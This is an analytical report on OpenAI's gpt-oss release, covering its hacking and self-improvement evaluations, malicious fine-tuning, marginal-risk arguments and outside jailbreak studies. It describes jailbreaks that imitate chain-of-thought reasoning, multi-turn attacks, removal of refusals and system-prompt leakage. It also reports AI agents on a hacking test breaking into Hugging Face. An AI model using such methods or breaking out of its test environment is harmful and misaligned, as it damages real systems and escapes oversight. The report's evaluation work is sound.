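OpenAI's hacking tests gave clearer results than its biology tests. None of the models it tested in the summer of 2025 could complete an attack on any of its five simulated networks without help, and malicious fine-tuning barely raised gpt-oss's scores on hacking exercises. gpt-oss also scored below OpenAI's hosted models on the self-improvement tests. These results were good reasons to place gpt-oss below High capability in August 2025, but the broader finding that AI models were weak at hacking was soon out of date. Less than 13 months later, OpenAI judged that one of its hosted models had reached Critical capability in hacking, the level above High.

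### Hacking exercises and simulated networks

In a capture-the-flag challenge, an exercise from hacking competitions, a contestant must find a short piece of text, the flag, hidden in a deliberately vulnerable program or website. The models worked on a Linux computer with common security tools installed. An expert at OpenAI sorted the challenges into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. At the upper two levels, a model had to combine at least two steps and could not simply copy a textbook example.

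A cyber range is an emulated network. The model receives an abstract goal and has to make a plan, find several weaknesses and use them in the right order. OpenAI had five ranges, one of medium difficulty and four of light difficulty.

| Range | Difficulty | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Online Retailer | medium | move between several machines behind a shopping website |
| Simple Privilege Escalation | light | gain higher access rights in a small network |
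| Basic C2 | light | set up remote control of an isolated machine |
| Azure SSRF | light | get from a badly written web server to a protected machine in the cloud |
| Taint Shared Content | light | work through a sequence of fairly simple weaknesses |

OpenAI tested the model on each cyber range in three ways. In the normal version, the model had only the goal and a login key. In the other two, it also had either a rough plan or part of the code for a solution.

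Wallace and colleagues treat failure on these tests as stronger evidence than success. People have already solved every capture-the-flag challenge, so a solution is guaranteed to exist, and the ranges are simpler than a real company's network. A model could therefore do well on the tests and still be unable to attack a defended organisation, but a model that fails them would probably fail at a real attack too. The team had no scores from human professionals, but expected that a professional could solve every range and most of the challenges.

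This reasoning works only if the model fails because it lacks the skill. If it fails because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, an attacker who gives it better tools or more time might succeed.

### Training, validation and final tests

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges from the high-school and collegiate sets and a set not sorted by level. It used Cybench to decide when to stop training, after dropping the few challenges that overlapped with its other sets. It kept the professional challenges and the ranges for the final test.

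This split prevented the model from scoring well by remembering challenges it had trained on, but it also limited OpenAI to measuring the effect of the training on its hardest challenges. The fine-tuned model may have improved more on easier challenges, but OpenAI had no unseen easier challenges on which to report results.

The challenges come from public competitions, and people post solutions online. OpenAI had o3 search for websites with solutions and blocked all of them, along with nearly every page that contained a challenge's name or flag. Wallace and colleagues saw no cheating with the browser. gpt-oss may still have read some solutions during its original training, but this would have raised its scores, so it doesn't weaken a finding that the scores were low.

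For each challenge, OpenAI gave the model 16 attempts and reported a figure called pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. In the standard formula, which Wei and colleagues also use, a model that succeeds *c* times in *n* attempts scores

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of *k* attempts that contain no success. With 16 attempts and *k* = 12, a model that solves a challenge once scores 75% on it, and a model that solves it twice scores 95%. A model can therefore score high on a challenge it rarely solves. This suits a worst-case estimate because an attacker can keep trying.

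### Scores before and after fine-tuning

| Test | Original gpt-oss-120b | After malicious fine-tuning | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collegiate challenges | second to o3 | not reported, because OpenAI trained on them | best |
| Professional challenges | slightly below the fine-tuned version | 3 points below o3 | best |
| Ranges, without help | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The gain on professional challenges was small enough to be noise. Wallace and colleagues call their error margins 95% confidence intervals, but they calculated them from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which covers only 90%. True 95% intervals would be somewhat wider, making the gain even harder to distinguish from chance.

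OpenAI ran 30 trials per test on the ranges, and no model succeeded unaided. Thirty straight failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 10% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker would have a good chance of succeeding at least once in a dozen tries. The result is more convincing because the models failed on all five ranges, including the four light ones.

OpenAI's two documents differ on whether the models could solve any scenario with hints. In the model card, OpenAI wrote that no model could solve any scenario "unaided or with hints". Wallace and colleagues wrote that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", which implies that at least one model solved something with a hint. The difference matters because an attacker with some knowledge of hacking could supply a rough plan. If hints were enough, gpt-oss might have helped such an attacker even if it couldn't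 work alone.

A score of zero for every model also doesn't show how close any of them came, since a model that completed four of five steps would score the same as one that failed at the start. The government testers who evaluated Kimi K3 in 2026 counted completed steps instead, which can show progress long before a model finishes a whole attack.

Comparing gpt-oss with o3 left more room for error in cybersecurity than in biology, where o3 was close to the High threshold. OpenAI had judged both o3 and ChatGPT agent to be well below High in cybersecurity, so gpt-oss could have matched or even slightly beaten o3 without coming near the threshold. OpenAI's case on cybersecurity depended on gpt-oss being weak in absolute terms, because the company did not test any Chinese open-weight model on hacking.

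### Why extra training helped so little

Removing refusals and adding a browser, which had helped most in biology, did not help with hacking. gpt-oss had never refused the exercises, and the fine-tuned model rarely used its browser. An AI model that classified the attempts labeled 74% as having no browsing and only 4% as having browsing that helped the model make progress.

The model failed mostly for reasons that had little to do with hacking. It misjudged how long its tools would run, waited on slow commands, used tools incorrectly and dropped promising approaches too early. Sometimes it gave up and guessed the flag. On the ranges, it underused the hints.

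Other researchers got much larger gains from less training material. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* reports improvements of up to 11.6 percentage points from 486 recorded solutions. Its best model had 32 billion parameters. The difference in gains is probably partly because gpt-oss started with more of the relevant training, as OpenAI argues. The tests also differed, since the CTF-Dojo results include InterCode-CTF, a collection of challenges from a high-school competition, while OpenAI measured its gain only on professional challenges.

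OpenAI also estimated what an attacker could achieve through persistence. Wallace and colleagues fitted the model's results to a curve in which the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α accounts for the model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If the attempts were independent, α would be 1. A lower value means each further attempt adds less. From this curve they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional set.

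They also wrote in a chart caption that reaching 50%, which they called professional human level, would take hundreds of attempts. That does not fit the curve very well. With independent attempts, 50% would take half as many tries as 75%, or about 184, and with α at 0.5 it would take only about 92. All these figures are rough, particularly if OpenAI fitted the curve to 16 attempts per challenge. But an attacker would need only one working attack rather than success on 75% of a test set, so the lower figures are also relevant.

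Whether an attacker can make hundreds of attempts depends on the target. Someone searching a copy of open-source code for flaws can try as often as their budget allows without anyone noticing. On a live network, repeated failures are likely to alert the defenders. Wallace and colleagues make this distinction, so their estimate is more reassuring about break-ins than about the search for new software flaws.

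The failure analysis is a mixed result for OpenAI. It explains why an attacker in 2025 would have gained little by collecting more hacking exercises. But better software around a model can partly correct poor timekeeping and clumsy tool use, and developers of ordinary coding assistants work hard to remove these faults. The UK AI Security Institute, as quoted on the blog monkfrom.earth, later warned that if hacking skill is a by-product of general progress, further increases could come in quick succession.

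### The self-improvement tests

A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if it improves on what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024 by as much as giving each of them an able engineering assistant would. In the model card, OpenAI reported three tests of skills that such an assistant would need.

SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from public software projects. The model gets the code and a problem description, writes a fix without seeing the tests that will check it, and passes if the tests succeed. OpenAI used 477 of the tasks for this comparison, and all its models performed similarly. In OpenAI's general results, gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4% at the highest reasoning setting, and gpt-oss-20b, which has less than a fifth of the parameters, scored 60.7%.

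The second test uses pull requests, which are proposed code changes, from OpenAI employees. The model starts with the code as it was before a change and has to reproduce the employee's change, and hidden tests check the result. This test comes closest to the High definition because its tasks are part of the job that the assistant would do. The gpt-oss models scored two percentage points below o4-mini.

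In PaperBench, a model must reproduce published AI research from scratch, including writing the code and running the experiments. The full benchmark has 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, and divides the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks. OpenAI used ten of the papers, choosing ones that needed less than 10 gigabytes of outside data.

o3 and o4-mini were the strongest models across the three tests. OpenAI had not classified either as High, so gpt-oss was unlikely to qualify. But the gaps were small, and the result depends more on OpenAI's classification of those two hosted models than on any weakness specific to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues list SWE-Lancer and interview questions for research engineers as further self-improvement tests, but the model card has no results for either in that category.

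OpenAI did no malicious fine-tuning for self-improvement because it saw no plausible chance of the model reaching High in that category. Wallace and colleagues add that gpt-oss's main training already included many software and research problems, so they expected further training to reveal little more. The hacking results support this view to some extent, since extra training on hacking added little, but OpenAI did not test the assumption for self-improvement.

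Self-improvement is also a different kind of threat, because someone trying to accelerate AI research needs chips, data and staff as well as a capable model, while someone planning a biological or computer attack needs only one dangerous skill from gpt-oss. A High finding on self-improvement would still have been a serious obstacle to release, because OpenAI could hardly have met the Framework's requirement for strong security controls while giving the weights away.

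### How quickly the hacking results aged

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), GPT-4o solved 19% of high-school hacking challenges, none of the collegiate ones and 1% of the professional ones, with ten attempts at each. By the time OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, it had stopped reporting high-school results in its model card because those challenges had become too easy to be informative.

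Progress then accelerated. Particle News reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's internal capture-the-flag tests in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. In February 2026 OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues had written in August 2025 that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below that level. This part of their conclusion held for OpenAI's own products for about six months.

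For the later GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI also added CVE-Bench, which uses known flaws in real web applications, and outside testing by the security company Irregular. It had reported neither for gpt-oss, although Daniel Kang, one of the three outside reviewers of the fine-tuning method, had helped create CVE-Bench.

The best hosted models can now complete some long simulated attacks. Irregular tested one without its usual safeguards against hacking in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The model solved 7 of 11 long scenarios and all 22 of the medium and hard shorter challenges at least once. It also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in several real systems. It solved only 19 of 197 challenges in another set, FrontierCyber, so testers still had some room to measure improvement.

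Open-weight models have advanced too. In the British and American government evaluation, Kimi K3 got about halfway through a long simulated attack on average. The simulated network was not one of OpenAI's test ranges, so the result can't be compared directly with gpt-oss's score of zero. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is much better than K3 at writing exploits, even though its training data was filtered.

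Newer software and stronger models to learn from could improve gpt-oss beyond what OpenAI measured. However, a capable attacker has little reason to put in that effort when newer open-weight models are already better.

### GPT-6 Astra and the 2025 test method

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a forthcoming hosted model. It confirmed the designation on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, that autumn.

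A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI based its decision on automated tests and on work by experts. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material before, so the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. While taking that test, Astra found and used two unknown flaws. In the expert-led work, it also turned new flaws in a hardened browser and operating system into working exploits.

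If OpenAI had planned to publish Astra's weights, the 2025 method would have produced a result quickly, because Astra was already past the High threshold before any malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI could release Astra only because it judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. These include programs that check requests across conversations, stricter treatment of risky accounts, and limited access to the most advanced hacking functions. Another monitor looks for unauthorised actions by the model. If it raises an alarm while another company's software is using Astra through the API, the task stops, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

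None of these would come with published weights, but Astra's refusal training would. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, further training could probably remove those refusals, as it did with gpt-oss.

A developer that wants to use the method on a weaker open-weight model today would need new tests, because many of the 2025 challenges are probably too easy or have appeared in training data. It would also need a new standard of comparison. Comparison with the best hosted model was reassuring only because that model was well below the High capability threshold. Today a model could be weaker than the best hosted model and still be dangerous.

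The testing has also become more dangerous. The AI agents in the Hugging Face incident were taking a hacking test when they broke in. Malicious fine-tuning would make such agents more skilled and less likely to refuse, so a developer would need much stronger isolation to test a model close to Critical this way. After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve such protections.

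The hardest decisions will probably be about models slightly below High. gpt-oss was so far below High in hacking that a few points lost to simple software or a small training set would not have changed OpenAI's conclusion. A stronger model would leave much less room for such errors. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trail hosted ones by four to seven months in general capabilities. If the same lag applies to hacking, an open-weight equal of OpenAI's first High model should have appeared between June and September 2026, and an equal of Astra would follow between January and April 2027.

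## Comparing the model with those already public

OpenAI made two arguments for releasing gpt-oss. The first was that the model was below High capability, which OpenAI's own tests supported. The second was that even a capable model adds little danger if people can already download others of similar ability. OpenAI made the second argument only for biology, the one field in which it had tested rival open-weight models.

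### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk with it minus the risk without it:

$$\text{marginal risk} = R_{\text{with release}} - R_{\text{without release}}$$

A model that gives accurate information about a dangerous virus adds little risk if a web search gives the same information. An earlier policy brief urged people to judge open models this way, by comparing them with closed models or older technology, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting called the Columbia Convening. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned the advice into a six-step assessment. The 25 people who wrote it included employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or distribute open-weight models.

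The table sets their six steps beside what OpenAI provided for gpt-oss in biology.

| Step | What the assessment should establish | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | who would cause harm, how, and with what resources | a skilled attacker with a seven-figure computing budget |
| Existing risk | how much danger there is without the open model | scores of rival models and human experts |
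| Existing defences | what already protects society | very little |
| Marginal risk | what the open model adds, given the first three steps | scores of gpt-oss beside those of its rivals |
| New defences | how easily society could counter the added risk | a general call to invest in resilience |
| Uncertainty | which assumptions the analysis depends on | a list of limitations |

OpenAI therefore compared the models' capabilities and inferred the risk from them. This is a reasonable shortcut, but a gap of a few points on a test might not matter to an attacker, or it might get a novice past the step where most attempts fail.

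Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. In their own worked examples, they judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone can fine-tune an open image model on a particular person and run it on a laptop.

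The first of those judgements now looks dated. In February 2024 the group knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated such searches with open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 has since turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Researchers did this as a test, but an attacker could download the same model.

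A developer also has to choose what to compare a release with. Kapoor and colleagues allow for several baselines, including a hypothetical one in which the developer offers the same model only through an API. OpenAI chose rival open-weight models. If it had compared publishing gpt-oss with hosting it, the difference would have included the filters, monitoring and account bans that it gave up. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosting is safe, though, because the safeguards on hosted models often fail too.

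### How close the rivals came

Only gpt-oss had a browser and extra biology training in OpenAI's tests, so the comparison understates what DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking could do. Wallace and colleagues point out that a rival that beats gpt-oss despite this disadvantage is probably more capable.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss was still the strongest open-weight model overall, and its browser and biology training probably don't explain its significant lead on TroubleshootingBench. If R1-0528, the best rival at debugging, had gained as many points from them as gpt-oss did, it would have caught up on ProtocolQA but remained about five points behind on TroubleshootingBench. This estimate is rough, because another model might respond better or worse to the same training, but gpt-oss led on TroubleshootingBench even before the extra training. The release therefore seems to have advanced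 open-weight models in debugging, the skill that mattered most to OpenAI's finding on High capability.

OpenAI's paper and model card describe the comparison differently. Wallace and colleagues compared other open-weight models with the released version of gpt-oss, without browsing, and found that on most tests at least one already scored "at or near" its level. In the model card's introduction, OpenAI made a stronger claim, that on most tests a rival nearly matched even a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss. Later in the card it repeated the weaker claim, and in the biology section it wrote that no single open model consistently outperformed the others.

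The stronger claim, that a rival came near the fine-tuned gpt-oss on most tests, is debatable. In the paper's figures, a rival beat it or came within about a point on two of OpenAI's four tests. The closest rival was four points behind on the third and seven on the fourth. The claim holds only if four points counts as near on the third test, where gpt-oss scored 28%. This check is approximate because the model card's figures come from a slightly different version of gpt-oss and include a virology test. An attacker could fine-tune any of these models, so the most useful comparison would have been between fine-tuned versions of all of them. Wallace and colleagues say they did not have the capacity to do that.

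The delay strengthened OpenAI's case by adding Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking to the comparison. A model's marginal risk can fall in this way while its developer waits, even if the model doesn't change. Epoch AI dates the release of Qwen3 Thinking to 25 July 2025, two weeks into the delay. The newer models made a clear difference on one test, Tacit Knowledge, where R1-0528 scored seven points below the fine-tuned gpt-oss and Kimi K2 scored only one point below it. On the two debugging tests, R1-0528 remained the strongest rival.

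Independent measurements of general ability support OpenAI more clearly. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, compared with 142.2 for R1-0528 and 145.8 for Qwen3 Thinking. The error ranges overlap, but nothing suggests that gpt-oss was ahead. Understanding AI's December 2025 guide, *The best Chinese open-weight models*, likewise concluded that no American open-weight model from that year was as good as the top Chinese ones.

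Models with equal scores can still differ in how useful they are to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues mention two differences they did not measure: how easily people can run and fine-tune a model, and how often it invents facts. Because gpt-oss needs far less hardware than Kimi K2, it probably adds some risk, but its tendency to invent facts may reduce that risk. Without a browser, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers to 78% of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA test, although OpenAI published no figures for the rivals.

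Tse and colleagues also recommend comparing a model with those already available, but they don't think a comparison on release day can determine how much harm will follow. They give DeepSeek-R1 as an example. If jailbreaks work on a model, better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and people can later weaken its safeguards further by fine-tuning it.

### Small steps that add up

Zhang treats OpenAI's Tacit Knowledge scores as a warning because the best open-weight and hosted models came close to the experts' combined score. The debugging results are less alarming, but the figures illustrate how a new model can look harmless compared with its rivals because they are already capable.

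The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a "boiling frog" scenario in which every developer compares its model only with the latest ones, and many small increases in risk could add up to a large one over time.

Here is a hypothetical example. On an invented test, the best open-weight model scores 20, and specialists agree that a score of 45 would be dangerous. Ten releases follow, each 3 points above the last. Every developer can truthfully report a small step, and with error margins as wide as those in OpenAI's tests, some could not distinguish it from zero. Yet the ten steps add up to 30 points. The ninth release takes the score from 44 to 47, past the danger level, with a step no bigger than the others. In symbols, where $R_n$ is the risk after release $n$,

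$$(R_1 - R_0) + (R_2 - R_1) + \dots + (R_{10} - R_9) = R_{10} - R_0$$

Epoch AI's index shows something similar with real models, though it measures general ability rather than danger.

| Open-weight model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 142.2 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | 145.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 |

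Consecutive models differ by at most 3.6 points and their error ranges overlap, but the ranges for the first and last models do not. Kimi K2.6 scores slightly above GPT-5 (150.0), which OpenAI had treated as High capability in biology as a precaution. This doesn't show that Kimi K2.6 has High capability in biology, since models with the same general score can differ in that area. But in less than a year, open-weight models reached the general level at which OpenAI had thought a hosted model needed extra safeguards.

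Wallace and colleagues accept the objection. They advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of releases could reach High or Critical capability even if no single release makes a clear jump.

The most direct answer is a fixed ceiling on risk. The 2025 safety report recommends that companies or regulators first decide how much risk is tolerable and then measure marginal risk against that level. OpenAI's High threshold can serve as such a ceiling because its baseline for biology is fixed at the tools available in 2021. Under a fixed ceiling, a developer would have to withhold the ninth model in the hypothetical example, however little risk it added over the eighth. OpenAI's ceiling is less firm because OpenAI keeps its pass marks secret and the Framework allows an exception when a rival releases a High model without comparable safeguards.

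A limit that only one company observes also cannot stop the series of releases. OpenAI released none of the five models in the table, and withholding gpt-oss would not have prevented their release. This supports OpenAI's view that releasing gpt-oss mattered little, but it is also a reason for limits that apply to every developer.

The 2025 report notes that a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable. For instance, a model that writes exploits is less dangerous to hospitals that patch their software faster. This is a good reason to invest in defence, but a developer deciding whether to publish a model next month can't count on such improvements.

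### What a release offers

Kapoor and colleagues do not present their six steps as a complete rule for deciding whether to release a model. The steps provide no way to weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit, or to count what society loses when a developer keeps a model private.

They describe a benefit to research. Scientists need weights to study how a model works internally, and having them makes it possible to repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire hosted models. OpenAI also avoided training gpt-oss to make its written reasoning look acceptable, partly so that researchers could study whether such reasoning reveals misbehaviour. Without the training data, however, outsiders can't properly trace the source of a bias or check whether the model had already seen a test's questions.

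Privacy and cost matter most to people who can't use a hosted service. OpenAI gives global health as an example, and gpt-oss-120b scored nearly as well as o3 on HealthBench, a test of realistic health conversations. A clinic that runs the model itself must also maintain and secure the system. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's finding that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, attributes much of the drop to open models, though it also campaigns for them. It found that 73% of large companies had adopted closed models and 57% open ones, so lower prices had not decided the choice for most buyers.

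The US government was probably most interested in the benefit of competing with China. Some organisations told Understanding AI that they could not use Chinese models because of their compliance rules or brand, and gpt-oss gave them an alternative. But gpt-oss did not change the market much. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of companies' usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in July 2026. Developers on OpenRouter can easily switch to a cheaper model, so the share may be lower elsewhere.

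If gpt-oss added little risk because similar models were already public, it should also have added little benefit. OpenAI can answer this only by pointing to its differences from those models, such as its small size, American origin and unaltered reasoning. The small size helps both attackers and lawful users, but the origin and unaltered reasoning are of no use to attackers, so the release could plausibly have helped lawful users more.

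The argument intensified in 2026 as open-weight models got better at hacking. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, the company asked hosted models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it defended itself with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In the same article, Papadatos calls this overstated and says the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

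Delangue is right that defenders need capable models that will not refuse them when they most need help. But a developer of hosted models could also meet that need by giving verified security teams fuller access. Papadatos has the stronger case where a defence takes time to reach its users, as with the Firefox fixes. Advocates of openness have a better reply in biology, where OpenAI made its argument about marginal risk, because anyone trying to build a biological weapon faces practical obstacles that a hacker does not.

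### The baseline in late 2026

A developer repeating OpenAI's argument today would have much stronger models to compare with. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available hosted model first reached the same score on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time.

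On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A hosted model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Raschka's figures for earlier launches show no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95. He notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer.

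Epoch AI's estimates of the general gap are similar, at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Open-weight models seem further behind in hacking. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a hosted model from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest American hosted models. In October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. All three assessments predate Kimi K3.1 Pro.

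How far open models appear to lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, found a lag of four to six months on public questions but eight to ten on private ones. The private results are probably the better guide, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Ordinary users barely notice the gap, though. In the voting that IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported for mid-November, people compared anonymous answers from two models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 45 points below the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Gemini's answer about 56% of the time.

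Most people also can't run the best open-weight models themselves. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports Mozilla's finding that in September the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 below. The models already available to an attacker with little money are therefore weaker than Raschka's figures suggest, and a new model of gpt-oss's size could add more risk from such attackers than its overall ranking implies.

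Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggested in November that the gap could widen to nine months, because Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips and American companies were making it harder to train on their models' answers. A wider gap would give defenders more time with the best hosted models before attackers could download anything similar. It would not lower the baseline, because the open-weight models already published would stay public. A developer that relied only on comparison with those models could release one as good at hacking as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which solved four-fifths of Moonshot's exploit tasks, and truthfully call the marginal risk small.

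## What others found after the release

The evidence since August 2025 mostly supports OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, but less strongly than the number of tests might suggest. Outside researchers mainly tested how well the model refused harmful requests, and OpenAI had never relied on refusals to make the release safe. By the day after the release, people were sharing copies with the refusals removed. What those copies can do matters more. US government testers found gpt-oss better at hacking than DeepSeek's models, but much worse than GPT-5, OpenAI's best hosted model that summer.

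### Default behaviour compared with o4-mini

OpenAI compared the gpt-oss models, as released, with o4-mini. On its standard set of harmful requests, gpt-oss usually came within one or two points of o4-mini. OpenAI no longer found this test informative because its recent models nearly always pass, so it added a harder set, Production Benchmarks, made up of longer conversations that resemble real use. On this set, gpt-oss-120b scored higher than o4-mini in nine of 11 categories, tied in one, and scored lower only on requests about violent crime.

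The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model behaved safely. The first four rows come from Production Benchmarks, and the last three come from tests of whether a user can override instructions from the company running the model.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 69.2 | 65.6 | 65.8 |
| Violent crime | 81.7 | 74.4 | 84.5 |
| Threatening harassment | 83.2 | 81.9 | 69.5 |
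| Intent to self-harm | 95.0 | 89.3 | 86.2 |
| Keeping the system message secret | 83.2 | 88.1 | 99.3 |
| Resisting a user's attempt to hijack it | 78.0 | 63.9 | 91.7 |
| Withholding a phrase the developer has banned | 90.9 | 66.1 | 91.2 |

With known jailbreaks, all three models avoided unsafe answers at least 96% of the time.

The last three rows show a weakness. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which a system message from whoever runs the model outranks the developer's message, which outranks the user's. gpt-oss-120b revealed its system message in 17% of tests, against less than 1% for o4-mini. OpenAI could not explain the difference. It warned that developers might be less able to stop jailbreaks of gpt-oss through system message instructions than OpenAI is with o4-mini.

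This affects lawful users more than attackers. OpenAI left it to businesses to build safeguards around gpt-oss, and a system message is the easiest one to add. Businesses can also fine-tune the model to resist the jailbreaks they encounter, but that takes more skill.

### Jailbreak tests by outside researchers

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago found gpt-oss-20b impressively robust in a short round of testing, but they could still exploit its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI had trained the model to reason about safety rules in this step, so text that imitates the reasoning can mislead it.

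*Mind the Gap* (2025) tested the same model both alone and as an agent, meaning inside software that lets it use tools and take several steps. The researchers drew 50 harmful goals at random from HarmBench, a public collection, and kept the 38 that the model refused when asked directly. The model failed to refuse the other 12 (24% of the 50) without any jailbreak. This is much worse than OpenAI's result, but the sample is small and the researchers used the lowest reasoning setting, which gives the model less time to reason about its rules. They found that the model had different weaknesses as an agent than it had alone, so testing it only alone could miss some of them.

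The largest gap between OpenAI's figures and an outsider's appeared in 2026, when Cisco, a maker of networking and security products, tested both sizes of the model. Its attacks succeeded 7% of the time against gpt-oss-120b and 14% against gpt-oss-20b when the attacker could send only one message. When the attacker could adjust the request after each reply, the rates rose to 61% and 80%. OpenAI's jailbreak test inserted known jailbreaks into prepared requests, so it did not measure attacks that adapt over a conversation.

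The multi-turn percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 98, so Cisco probably held about 98 conversations with each model. The margin of error would then be roughly ten points, which is too small to explain the jump. Cisco sells software that protects AI models, so it has an interest in showing that they need protection. It also tested the models without the filters a careful business would add, and acknowledges that attacks on a protected system would succeed less often.

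Other open-weight models were easier to misuse without any alteration. NIST's September 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The evaluation covered gpt-oss, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Opus 4, but the 8% is a combined figure, so gpt-oss may have done better or worse. DeepSeek's model was probably still easier to misuse than gpt-oss in the summer of 2025.

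gpt-oss is convenient to study because researchers can run it on their own machines and read its reasoning. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives both as reasons for choosing gpt-oss-20b as the main target for an automated attack system.

None of these studies repeated OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning, so they say little about its worst-case estimate.

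### The $500,000 red-teaming challenge

On the day of the release, OpenAI opened a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, to find unreported flaws in gpt-oss-20b. Under the rules in Sculley, Marks and Howard's *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (2025), each team had three weeks to submit up to five findings. The judges scored each finding on how severe the harm was, how many people it could affect, how new it was, how reliably others could reproduce it and how much others could learn from its method. Three of the seven judges came from OpenAI, and the others included researchers from Anthropic, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Ten winners were to receive $50,000 each.

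OpenAI's red-teaming contest attracted over 5,900 participants and more than 600 teams, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) by MCML, a machine-learning centre in Munich. An MCML member reached the top 20 with a study of weaknesses in safety training that relies on reasoning. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, was among the ten winners for its work on agents, which *Mind the Gap* describes.

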